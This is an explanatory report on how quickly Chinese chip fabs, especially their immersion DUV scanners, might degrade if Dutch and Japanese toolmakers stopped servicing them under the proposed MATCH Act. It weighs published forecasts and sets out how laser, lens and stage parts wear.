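# How fast Chinese chip factories would degrade without vendor maintenance

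## What toolmakers do in Chinese fabs and what a cut-off would remove

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines come from a small number of specialist toolmakers, most of them American, Dutch or Japanese. For as long as a machine runs, its toolmaker normally maintains, repairs and calibrates it, and supplies the spare parts and software. Chinese fabs, including those that make China's AI chips, depend on this servicing much as fabs elsewhere do. Washington has already barred American toolmakers from servicing China's most advanced fabs, and a bill now in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. If they did, some experts expect the machines would stop within a year, while others think Chinese engineers could keep many of them running.

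### How a wafer becomes chips

A fab builds a chip in dozens of layers, most of them made by repeating the same cycle. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of metal or insulator. Another machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned plate to print the layer's pattern into the resist. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the resist has left it bare. Inspection tools look for defects and measure overlay, which is how accurately the new pattern lines up with those beneath it. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps over about three months. A saw then cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies. The yield is the share of dies that work.

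How fine a pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in a single exposure is k₁λ/NA. Half-pitch is the width of one line in a row of evenly spaced lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best machines China has been able to buy are immersion DUV scanners, which use 193 nm deep ultraviolet light and hold a film of water between lens and wafer. The water raises NA to 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch is about 36 nm, or a pattern that repeats every 72 nm. The tightest wiring in the chips the industry labels "7 nm" repeats roughly every 40 nm.

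Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and can print such wiring in a single exposure. The Dutch company ASML, their only maker, has never shipped one to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Chinese fabs therefore use multi-patterning, in which they print one layer in several exposures, with the lines of the second falling between the lines of the first. A related technique uses extra deposition and etching to turn each printed line into two. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of DUV machines and make advanced logic chips this way.

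Multi-patterning works, but it requires more machine time and more precision than EUV. A layer that needs one pass through an EUV scanner needs two or more through a DUV scanner, with more etching in between. Where the gap between two lines is 20 nm, an overlay error of 5 nm takes up a quarter of it. A Chinese fab that uses multi-patterning therefore relies on good servicing to keep its scanners both running and precise.

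### What the engineers do, and who they are

ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of deposition and etching tools, station field service engineers at fabs full-time, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which draws on conversations with people in government and the industry. Much of their work is scheduled maintenance. An engineer takes a tool out of production, cleans it, replaces the consumables (parts that wear out) and runs test wafers before handing it back. Emergency repair is the same work under time pressure, since wafers pile up behind a stopped machine. Calibration corrects the slow drift of lenses, sensors and moving stages, and on a scanner it keeps overlay within bounds.

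Toolmakers provide the rest of their support from outside the fab. They ship spare parts, including vendor-only parts, which a fab can get or install only with the toolmaker's help. They also write and update the software that runs the tools. When on-site engineers cannot find a fault, specialists elsewhere can use the machine's data to diagnose it remotely.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the first version of the MATCH Act, defines "servicing" broadly. The definition covers both remote and in-person work, including installation, repair, firmware updates, process adjustments, training, and sharing best practice in maintenance. Including the last two would stop a toolmaker from teaching its Chinese customers to maintain their tools without its help. The definition leaves out the supply of spare parts, which the bill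 treats separately as exports, so a fab could in principle lose the toolmaker's engineers but still get parts, or the other way round.

Most of the engineers are Chinese and would not have to leave China. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit locally, and that only some specialised jobs bring people from the Netherlands or elsewhere. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese firms. If the toolmakers withdrew, ChinaTalk argues, Chinese fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. This is a strong argument against a sudden halt, but it applies best to routine work, because the engineers would no longer have access to their old employer's parts warehouse, software updates or specialists abroad. ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem for the fabs than labour.

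### Who may service what today

American toolmakers have been out of China's advanced fabs since October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed its first broad controls on chipmaking equipment. The rules keep out Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make deposition and etching tools, and KLA, which makes inspection tools. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, still kept producing chips.

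Dutch and Japanese toolmakers largely continue to service equipment in Chinese fabs. According to ChinaTalk, both governments allow this even for machines they would no longer let the companies sell there. The Netherlands began limiting exports of some DUV scanners in 2023, for example, but ASML can still repair scanners that a Chinese fab already owns and could not order now. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which supports the bill, criticizes the same gap. Vendor support is therefore already partly cut off, depending on the toolmaker's nationality. Chinese fabs have lost it for much of their inspection, etching and deposition equipment but kept it for lithography, where China is least able to replace it.

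The MATCH Act aims to close that gap. The version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) would stop ASML from selling immersion DUV scanners to China. It would also stop foreign toolmakers from supplying the advanced fabs of SMIC and of the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and require a licence for servicing there. Allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt matching rules, after which Washington would apply its own to their companies. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to Chinese state media (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that his foreign ministry had already told POLITICO that such measures were "unacceptable between partners". The bill is not law as of 5 December 2026, but the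 annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, will probably include it. Drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add it, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, also reports his endorsement. The negotiators had not released the text as of 4 December.

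### Four things that "degrade" can mean

People who predict that Chinese fabs would degrade without servicing may mean quite different events, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most drastic outcome is that a tool stops working permanently. This happens when a part fails that nobody in China can supply or install, leaving the machine useful only for spare parts. The experts ChinaTalk cites for the one-year figure seem to mean this, since they speak of tools becoming inoperable.

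A less severe possibility is a fall in availability, the share of time in which a tool is fit to run production. A repair that used to take two days could take two weeks, because engineers would have to diagnose the fault without the toolmaker's data or wait for a part to arrive by an indirect route. Every machine would still work some of the time, but the fleet would finish fewer wafers.

Yield can also fall while all the machines run at full speed. A scanner that has drifted out of calibration keeps exposing wafers, but the alignment between layers (overlay) gets worse and more dies fail. Layers that need multi-patterning would be affected first. Outsiders would have trouble seeing the decline, since fabs rarely publish their yields and wafer output would look normal.

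Finally, a fab may keep its output and yield steady but lose the ability to improve. Toolmakers' engineers help customers tune processes and install upgrades. Without that help, a fab might go on making the same generation of chip while its foreign competitors moved to the next. FDD Action predicts that an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet "obsolete within a few years". Taken literally, "obsolete" describes this kind of loss, because an obsolete scanner can still print wafers.

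A little arithmetic shows how the first three combine. Suppose that scanners are the bottleneck in a fab. Then

good dies per month = N × A × W × D × Y

where N is the number of working scanners, A their availability, W the number of finished wafers a month that one scanner could support if it never stopped, D the number of dies on a wafer, and Y the yield. Take an invented fab with ten scanners, 90% availability and 50% yield. If two scanners die, output falls by a fifth. It falls by exactly as much if all ten survive but availability slips to 72%, or if nothing changes except that yield drops to 40%. If all three happen together, output falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of what it was. Modest losses of each kind can thus nearly halve production without anything that looks like a collapse. The loss of the ability to improve does not enter the formula at all. It shows up later, in how much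 computing each die can do compared with a foreign one.

### Full and partial cut-offs

In a full cut-off, every foreign supplier withdraws its engineers, parts, software and remote help at the same time. The forecast that machines would become inoperable within a year makes sense only for something close to this. The MATCH Act could lead to a much less complete cut-off.

How much servicing would stop depends largely on how officials handle licences. The original bill in the U.S. House of Representatives told them to refuse all applications to service tools in the fabs it covered, as did the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Reuters reported that by mid-April the House sponsor had dropped that instruction but kept the licence requirement. Faisal says that under the December compromise, too, ASML would need American permission but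 would not face an outright ban. The same law could therefore stop nearly all servicing under one administration and change very little under another. ChinaTalk expects the current administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

Countries may also respond differently. If the Netherlands complied and Japan did not, Chinese fabs would lose support for their scanners but keep it for Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition tools. If a country refused, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States claim jurisdiction over goods made anywhere in the world with American technology, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The rule is powerful, but a similar attempt failed in 1982. The Reagan administration ordered the European subsidiaries of American firms to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told them to resume, and Washington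 gave way within months, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk doubts that the allies would go that far this time, because the dispute affects company profits, not their energy supply. Toolmakers would also face pressure from China, whose State Council issued regulations in April that allow countermeasures against foreign laws of this type.

A cut-off might also stop deliveries from the toolmakers' own suppliers. A DUV scanner can't print without the light from its excimer laser, which needs periodic replacement and comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to settle whether these firms could keep delivering lasers if ASML's engineers had to stay away. The first House text suggested they could not, because it covered components as well as whole machines and applied to foreign goods with any controlled American content, but the sponsor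 has since narrowed the bill. If deliveries stopped, a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might fill part of the gap.

Some fabs would still be serviced after a cut-off. The first versions of the bill exempted existing fabs in China owned by companies headquartered abroad, but covered every SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facility. The narrower House version, according to Reuters, focuses on facilities where the US government already bans American tools. If that wording holds, SMIC's older fabs could keep receiving parts and visits from engineers while its advanced ones did not, and inspectors would have to make sure nothing moved between them.

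Chinese fabs would also have warning of a cut-off. Both first versions of the bill allowed the 150-day period to be extended once, by up to 90 days, and both acknowledged that China might use the delay to stockpile equipment. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the final text kept the extension, the first deadline would be 30 May 2027 and the latest possible one 28 August. Until then, Chinese fabs could keep ordering any parts that their suppliers' governments still let them buy.

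## Published estimates and where they come from

The benefit of those extra months depends on how quickly the machines would decline afterwards, but very few people have published a figure. The most common estimate is a year, based largely on one unnamed expert's remark about how often ASML services its scanners. Most other forecasts give no timeframe, and ASML's chief executive says the machines might not stop.

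### The one-year forecast

CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a short policy essay by Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan, predicts that China's fleet of immersion DUV scanners would "significantly degrade" in a year without specialised maintenance, which it says only ASML can provide. It cites one unnamed "semiconductor manufacturing expert" as saying this maintenance is needed about every six months, and makes the one-year prediction in the next sentence.

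That prediction has no attribution, so the authors seem to have inferred the year from the six months. They also don't explain what "significantly" means. It could describe a fleet that had lost a fifth of its availability or one in which most machines stood idle. They suggest that the scanners could last as long as 30 years with servicing, again without giving a source.

The essay also argues that a cut-off would force Beijing to choose between rescuing old tools and developing new ones, because China has few top lithography engineers. Beijing would face that choice only if Chinese engineers could keep at least some ASML scanners running, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only ASML can do the work.

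Four months later, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) wrote in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, that China's scanners need specialised maintenance roughly every six months. Their endnote for this figure cites only the CNAS essay, so both publications rely on the same person's remark.

Fedasiuk and Torres also change the claim slightly. The CNAS paper says only ASML can do the servicing, while they write that ASML "often" does the work on site, which leaves room for others to do it. Instead of repeating the one-year forecast, they say the fleet could keep running indefinitely if servicing continues, and don't say how long it would last otherwise.

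Some experts in ChinaTalk's article go further than CNAS and expect Tokyo Electron's machines, as well as ASML's, to become permanently inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk doesn't name its experts either. Its author spoke to people in government and the industry, so he may have heard the figure independently, but he may also have been repeating the CNAS estimate, which had been public for months. The one-year forecast may therefore have only one source.

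According to an older Tom's Hardware article, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, ASML's advanced DUV tools in Chinese fabs "may become inoperable next year" if the Dutch went ahead with a ban. "Next year" was probably when the ban would start, not an estimate of how long a scanner lasts without vendor maintenance. Bloomberg had reported the Dutch plan, and TrendForce's *ASML Might Not Be Able to Provide Advanced Chipmaking Maintenance Services* (2024) gives 2025 as the earliest date for it to take effect.

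Another range, 6 to 18 months, has even weaker support. It comes from an unsigned commentary on the investment site AllMind, posted below a summary of an Investing.com article, *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*, about research by the brokerage Bernstein. Bernstein's analysts say the bill could freeze maintenance and repairs and in effect cap China's advanced capacity, but the range is not theirs. The commentary, which offers investors advice on the timing of the law's effects, places most of the damage to "tool uptime, yields, and node migration" within 6 to 18 months but gives no evidence for that range. It also says that China may have bought enough tools and spares to keep making older chips for longer than the headlines suggest.

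### Forecasts with no date

The strongest statement from a named source is by Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department. He told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that without ASML's servicing China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines (McGuire, 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*), but he did not say how soon they would stop.

Later in the same testimony, McGuire made a weaker claim, that restrictions on servicing would probably cause China's advanced chip production to degrade, whereas without them China might keep its 7 nm production going for the foreseeable future. He documents many other points in footnotes but gives no source for either claim. He may have seen evidence in government that he could not cite, but people outside government would be unable to assess it.

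Market analysts mostly expect the factories to degrade gradually. Suri (2026), writing for the policy research firm Capstone in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, thinks a ban could degrade China's installed base "over time" because the tools need frequent and complex maintenance. The technology news site The Next Web also says "over time" and expects the damage to reduce yield.

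In July 2026, the market research firm TrendForce said it expected the loss of vendor maintenance to cause long-term harm to efficiency, yield and capacity utilization, and suggested that this harm could last longer than the effect of a ban on new machines. Chinese fabs could hire third parties for maintenance, but TrendForce doubts that these firms could fully replace the toolmaker's precision components, proprietary software and process settings. The Chinese trade outlet ICSmart, which TrendForce quotes elsewhere, also considers the loss of maintenance more damaging than the loss of new sales.

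Some in the Chinese industry seem to share the worry. On 20 June 2026 Zhang Peng, who works on policy at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, published an article about the MATCH Act on his WeChat account. He explained why the industry regards the bill as a major threat, according to Trivium China's *Why China's chip industry fears the MATCH Act* (2026). The threat includes the ban on new machines as well as the limits on servicing, so the article is only indirect evidence about maintenance. It does show that the confident tone of much Chinese press coverage is not universal.

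Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume manufacturing of its own immersion DUV machines in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. This is an estimate of when replacements might arrive, not how long the existing machines will run, but the length of any shortage depends on both. If the existing machines failed after one year and Chinese machines arrived in two to five, advanced fabs would go one to four years with few working scanners. If the existing machines declined slowly over five years, there might be no gap.

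### The case that the fabs would keep running

Alan Estevez ran the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, under President Biden. He pressed allies to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China, but thought some servicing was not worth restricting. In early 2024, the administration was urging the Netherlands to halt the servicing of sensitive machines that Chinese companies had bought before Dutch controls took effect that January, according to Fortune (2024).

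Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China* describes a press conference on 27 March 2024 at which Estevez explained the aim. He said his bureau wanted toolmakers to stop servicing key components, where the work was "way more complicated" or involved "more serious parts". Washington was not trying to restrict "routine servicing", he said, because Chinese companies could do that on their own. He did not specify the key components.

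Estevez still expected a ban to do harm, but a different kind than the one-year forecast suggests. If he was right, a fab that lost ASML's support would continue most of its routine maintenance and have trouble only when a scanner needed complex work or a part that nobody in China could supply. The fab would then lose scanners one at a time, at a rate that depended on how often those parts failed and how many spares it had.

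ChinaTalk similarly separates labour from parts. It argues that the fabs would not "screech to a halt" because local engineers would stay behind, but acknowledges that export controls could complicate their hiring. According to an ASML job advert, candidates must have legal authorisation to work with the technology under American export controls that the post involves. ChinaTalk doubts that this excludes Chinese engineers, since few Mandarin speakers of other nationalities are likely to apply for field service jobs in Shanghai.

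ChinaTalk adds that unauthorised suppliers, which sell parts made from leaked designs, are common throughout the industry. Chinese etching and deposition tools are also at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so a fab could in time replace some foreign machines instead of repairing them. Lithography is the exception, and ChinaTalk warns that losing ASML's machines might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. Its optimism about the fabs therefore depends on Chinese engineers keeping those machines running.

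In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, the machines would not necessarily stop, and people working under another brand would start servicing them at once. He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers' equipment, and that those fabs were still running normally. He was speaking at an event held by the news outlet Semafor, where he shared the stage with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, reports the exchange for the Chinese site Guancha.

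The Guancha article's headline states flatly that Chinese fabs could still run normally without ASML, but Fouquet was more cautious about his own machines. His example also leaves open how well the fabs run, because a fab can run every day while its yield falls or its repairs take longer. In 王's account, Fouquet names neither the toolmakers nor the fabs.

*ASML总裁急了：切断光刻机售后也没用 中国工厂依然能造芯* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, suggests that the other brand would be Nikon, Canon or a domestic company. Of the two Japanese companies, only Nikon makes immersion scanners. If Japan joined the cut-off, neither could openly take over ASML's work. That would leave Chinese firms, which have never built an immersion scanner that sells in volume and would have to learn much of the job on their customers' machines.

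*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, predicts that Chinese companies would quickly learn to maintain the scanners themselves, and describes this as the main danger of the bill. It estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners worth more than $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna would be free to service them and copy them part by part. Aishengna could also obtain the data the scanners generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the fabs cannot see.

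This last detail also makes a smooth handover less likely. If the fabs cannot see the data today, whoever took over would at first have to find faults without it, and repairs would presumably take longer until they worked out how to read it. @lithos_graphein does not estimate how long that would take. The same writer rejects the idea that China will be making its own immersion scanners by 2030, and recommends leaving ASML in place while the chips China can make with its present tools slowly become obsolete.

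Dutch critics of the MATCH Act warn that a freeze on maintenance might not stop China's progress, because its chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they own. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports this argument, drawing on the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*.

### The forecasts side by side

The table is ordered roughly from the fastest predicted decline to the slowest. If a forecaster does not specify the kind of degradation, the third column gives the closest fit.

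| Who and when | Forecast if vendor servicing ends | Kind of degradation | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in ChinaTalk, 2026 | All ASML and Tokyo Electron tools inoperable within a year | Tools stop for good | None; experts unnamed |
| CNAS, December 2025 | Scanner fleet degrades "significantly" in a year | Unclear | One unnamed expert's six-month service interval |
| AllMind's commentary on *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*, 2026 | Main damage within 6–18 months | Availability, yield and lost improvement | None |
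| FDD Action, 2026 | Huawei's fleet "obsolete within a few years" | Lost improvement | An advocacy group's own prediction |
| McGuire, November 2025 | China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines; no time | Tools stop | None |
| Fedasiuk and Torres, April 2026 | No time; fleet lasts indefinitely if servicing continues | Tools stop | The CNAS essay |
| Suri, April 2026 | Installed base degrades "over time" | Unclear | Frequency and complexity of maintenance |
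| The Next Web, 2026 | Capacity degrades "over time" | Yield | Need for regular maintenance |
| TrendForce, July 2026 | Long-term harm; no time | Availability and yield | Third parties would struggle to replace parts, software and settings |
| Estevez, March 2024, in Export Compliance Daily | Chinese firms manage routine work but not key components | Some tools stop or wait longer for repair | His judgement as head of US export controls |
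| ChinaTalk's own view, 2026 | No sudden halt; parts a bigger problem than labour | Availability | Local hiring; talks with government and industry |
| Fouquet, November 2026, in 王 | Machines would not necessarily stop | Denies that tools would stop | Other toolmakers' machines that lost servicing |
| @lithos_graphein, November 2026 | A Chinese toolmaker takes over about 350 scanners | Denies that tools would stop | 30 years in lithography |

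None of these forecasters published failure rates, repair records or a model. They also disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about maintenance. The experts who expect machines to fail within a year assume that nobody takes over the toolmaker's maintenance, while Fouquet and @lithos_graphein assume that somebody takes it over almost immediately. A scanner could well fail within a year if nobody maintained it and still run for many years under a competent Chinese maintenance team.

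### From a six-month interval to a one-year failure

The CNAS inference is the only one based on an explicit number. If ASML visits each scanner every six months, and visits to a large fleet are spread evenly over time, half of the machines would have missed a visit three months after a cut-off. All of them would have missed one visit after six months and two after a year.

Getting from there to serious degradation requires assuming that nobody else carries out the visits, and that the fabs have no spare parts in store despite months of warning. Estevez's remark casts doubt on the first assumption, since a visit every six months sounds a lot like the routine servicing he thought Chinese companies could manage.

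The remaining assumption is that a scanner gets much worse after two missed services. It might, but the interval alone can't show it. Engineers choose a service interval so that few machines fail before the next visit, and what happens to a machine that runs past it depends on how its parts wear. A standard formula for this is the Weibull distribution. It gives the chance S(t) that a machine is still working t months after its last service:

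S(t) = exp[−(t/η)^k]

Here η sets the typical lifetime, and k measures how tightly failures bunch around it. With k = 1, failures are random and an old part is no more likely to break than a new one. With a high k, parts last reliably for a while and then wear out at about the same time. Doubling the time from 6 months to 12 multiplies the exponent by 2^k, so η drops out:

S(12) = S(6)^(2^k)

The next table applies this to invented values for a machine serviced just before the cut-off and not afterwards. "Failure" means a fault that only the toolmaker could repair.

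| Chance of failure within 6 months | Within 12 months if k = 2 | Within 12 months if k = 3 | Within 12 months if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |

With the same six-month service interval, the share of machines that fail within a year ranges from 4% to 81%. The real fleet would do somewhat worse than the table shows, because most scanners would already be some way past their last service when the cut-off began. A scanner that was just due for service would be 18 months past its last one by the end of the year. In the case with a 5% risk and k = 3, its chance of failure would be 75% instead of 34%. The CNAS forecast could be right, but confirming it would require data on how scanner parts fail, which the essay doesn't include.

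Six months also probably doesn't describe ASML's servicing very well. ChinaTalk calls maintenance a constant process, so a six-monthly visit could be at most one part of it, and service intervals vary by component. If daily maintenance matters more than the periodic visit, an unmaintained scanner could start to drift well before six months. But daily work is also what the locally hired engineers know best, so it would be the easiest part for a Chinese fab to continue.

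Under the one-year rule, China's advanced fabs should have been in serious trouble by the end of 2023, because their American tools lost vendor support in October 2022, yet SMIC continued to make chips. Scanners may be harder to maintain than those tools, and McGuire argues that Dutch and Japanese support helped the fabs keep operating and even improve their yields. Still, this case makes it hard to treat a year as a general rule for machines that lose vendor support.

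### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

Analysts had to judge a milder version of the same problem in 2025, when the US Commerce Department revoked a waiver that had let Samsung and SK Hynix send equipment freely to their Chinese plants since 2022. The two South Korean companies make a large part of their memory chips in those plants, with many American tools. The department also revoked a similar waiver for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, with both changes taking effect in 2026. It said it intended to license whatever the plants needed to keep operating, but not expansions or upgrades.

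In *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, by John Liu of CNN, Sanjeev Rana of the brokerage CLSA called it "cumbersome" to apply for licences for all the adjustments, maintenance and updates that a fab needs. He thought delays could disrupt production and push up memory prices. Even if the licences came through in time, he expected the plants to become much less competitive and doubted that they could keep making memory chips in the longer term. Troy Stangarone of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology expected the two companies to lose market share to Chinese rivals as their equipment aged. None of the analysts Liu quotes predicted that the machines would stop.

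Bernstein estimates that the two companies' Chinese plants account for 15% of the world's NAND memory, which keeps data without power, and 10% of its DRAM, the faster kind that computers use as working memory. Liu reports the same figures. If analysts had expected the plants to fail within a year, they would have been forecasting a worldwide memory shortage.

The Korean case resembles the MATCH Act in its December form, which would also make servicing depend on American licences. Rana's worry about delays applies quite directly there, because waiting for a repair permit reduces availability even if the permit always arrives. But Washington wanted the Korean plants to keep running, and their toolmakers never had to leave. SMIC could expect much less favourable treatment from American licensing officials. The forecasts for Samsung and SK Hynix are therefore better read as a lower limit on the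 harm to a Chinese fab than as a prediction of it.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

ASML has the best information about its scanners and the most money at stake. IO+ estimates that $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue is at risk and puts total sales to China at up to $9 billion, while Suri puts the total at up to $8 billion. China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that the company expects about 20% in 2026. The same article quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, as saying that the Act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

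Fouquet therefore has an obvious reason to tell an American official that a servicing ban would not work. It is still slightly odd for a toolmaker to say this in public, since customers pay for ASML's service partly because they think nobody else can provide it. His claim also fits a concern ASML has had for some time. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* explains that the company wants to keep control of its machines in China because sensitive information could leak if Chinese firms took over maintenance. That fear makes sense only if ASML thinks those firms could do at least part of the maintenance themselves.

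On the other side, the CNAS essay, Fedasiuk and Torres's report, and McGuire all recommend an end to allied servicing. Their case depends on the ban harming Chinese fabs, particularly since the essay and the report both accept that tighter controls would cost allied companies sales. People who believe a measure would work naturally campaign for it, so this doesn't make them wrong, but it does make it more important to know who their expert was. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and foreign competitors have serviced fabs that the three companies may not enter. An expert from one of these companies or from ASML would have an interest in the answer, but the reader can't tell whether the expert came from any of them.

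Estevez's position is harder to classify. He wanted Dutch agreement, and a request that left out routine work would have been easier for the Dutch to accept. But he was also publicly conceding that Chinese firms could do part of the toolmakers' job, which weakened the argument for a complete ban, and he had little to gain by exaggerating their skill. His remark is probably the most useful single piece of testimony here, though he gave no figure.

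The forecasters with the least at stake, such as TrendForce and the analysts who commented on the Korean plants, tend to expect a slow decline. But they have less direct knowledge of the machines than ASML does, and none of them says how slow the decline would be.

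## What wears out in chipmaking tools and how it lowers output and yield

How fast a fab would decline depends on which parts wear out, how long they last and whether local engineers can replace them. Immersion DUV scanners matter most, because China has no good substitute for them. The best-documented deadline is for the scanner's laser, which needs new parts after roughly seven months to a year of heavy use. Most other parts fail less predictably. Many also spoil chips before they stop the machine, so a fab could lose a large share of its AI chips while its scanners were still running nearly all the time.

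### The laser

A scanner's excimer laser produces pulses of light by passing an electrical discharge through a gas containing argon and fluorine up to 6,000 times a second. Each discharge slightly erodes the electrodes, and the light slowly damages the windows and mirrors in its path. Wear therefore depends more on the number of pulses than on age, and laser makers rate the life of their parts in billions of pulses.

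Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary, said in a 2017 press release that its earlier immersion lasers needed service every 30 billion pulses, which a high-volume fab reached in seven or eight months. That is about 4 billion pulses a month, or a quarter of what the laser would produce if it fired continuously at full speed.

The table applies this rate to other published lifetimes. The oldest are specifications from Gigaphoton's *ArF Light Source targets immersion lithography tools* (2006), and the newest are from *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018), a conference paper on a later Gigaphoton laser. The scanner maker Nikon gave the figure for gas refills in 2009.

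| Part or service | Source | Life in billions of pulses | Calculated time at 4 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas refill | Nikon, 2009 | up to 2 | 2 weeks |
| Front and rear mirrors | Gigaphoton, 2006 | 12 | 3 months |
| First laser chamber (oscillator) | Gigaphoton, 2006 | 20 | 5 months |
| Second laser chamber (amplifier) | Gigaphoton, 2006 | 30 | 7–8 months |
| Scheduled service, older lasers | Cymer, 2017 | 30 | 7–8 months |
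| Scheduled service after upgrade | Cymer, 2017 | 40 | 10 months |
| Laser chamber | Gigaphoton paper, 2018 | 70 | 17–18 months |
| Line-narrowing module, which keeps the light to one wavelength | Gigaphoton paper, 2018 | 110 | 27–28 months |

Laser lifetimes have grown a lot, so the age of a fab's lasers matters. Cymer (2020) says that the laser it developed for ASML's NXT:2050i scanner runs for about a year between scheduled services. Cymer offered its 2017 upgrade for installed lasers only to customers in its service programme. A fab that lost vendor support would have to keep its older lasers on the shorter schedule. That schedule is the closest public match to the disputed six-month maintenance figure, although it covers only the laser.

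A laser chamber may keep working past its rated life. As its electrodes wear, the laser generally needs more voltage to produce the same energy, and its pulses become less even. A fab could keep using the chamber for a while if it accepted more variation in the width of the lines it prints.

Local engineers could probably do most of the maintenance on a laser. Gas refills are largely automatic, and the chambers and optics come as modules, which Gigaphoton advertised as easy to replace. Getting new modules would be harder, since a fab can't make the electrodes or the coated optics itself. Unless Chinese suppliers could provide them, a laser would run only as long as the fab's stock of modules lasted.

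### The lens, the wafer stages and the water

The projection lens would be among the hardest parts for a Chinese fab to replace, but it degrades slowly. It is made mainly of fused silica, a very pure glass that becomes denser under 193 nm light, which distorts the image. Before 193 nm scanners entered production, Oldham and Schenker warned in *193-nm lithographic system lifetime as limited by UV compaction* (1997) that this effect could limit the life of the whole machine. They noted that engineers could observe the change in the glass after about a million pulses, and they expected a production scanner to need 20 billion a year.

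At the rate Cymer gives, a busy scanner now uses more than twice that. Lenses survive partly because engineers have made the pulses longer and lowered their peak energy, which Nikon's 2009 article lists among the features that protect the lens. Scanners can also correct some of the damage. According to ASML's product page for the TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di, one of its immersion scanners, the lens elements have manipulators that correct distortions. These could hide a slow decline until the distortion exceeded their range, but ASML doesn't say how long that would take.

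The lowest surface of the lens touches the water, which can carry chemicals from the resist. Liberman, Rothschild and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of photoacid generator leaching on optics photocontamination in 193-nm immersion lithography*, added known amounts of one resist chemical to pure water to see how it affected the optics. They found that even low concentrations may contaminate the lens when exposed to light, and that the process is complex and nonlinear. A fab can limit the problem by choosing a suitable resist and cleaning regularly, but it couldn't rebuild a permanently damaged lens.

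The wafer stages move each wafer under the lens on a table covered with tiny raised pins, whose tips must all lie in one plane. If a pin wears down or a particle settles on it, the wafer no longer lies flat, and the scanner prints that spot out of focus or out of place. The pins can corrode where they touch the silicon. *Lithography apparatus with improved stability* (2023), a patent application, proposes coatings one molecule thick that would make the wafer corrode instead. The Dutch technology journalist René Raaijmakers lists a more wear-resistant table among the new features of the NXT:2050i, so wear was presumably a problem on earlier models.

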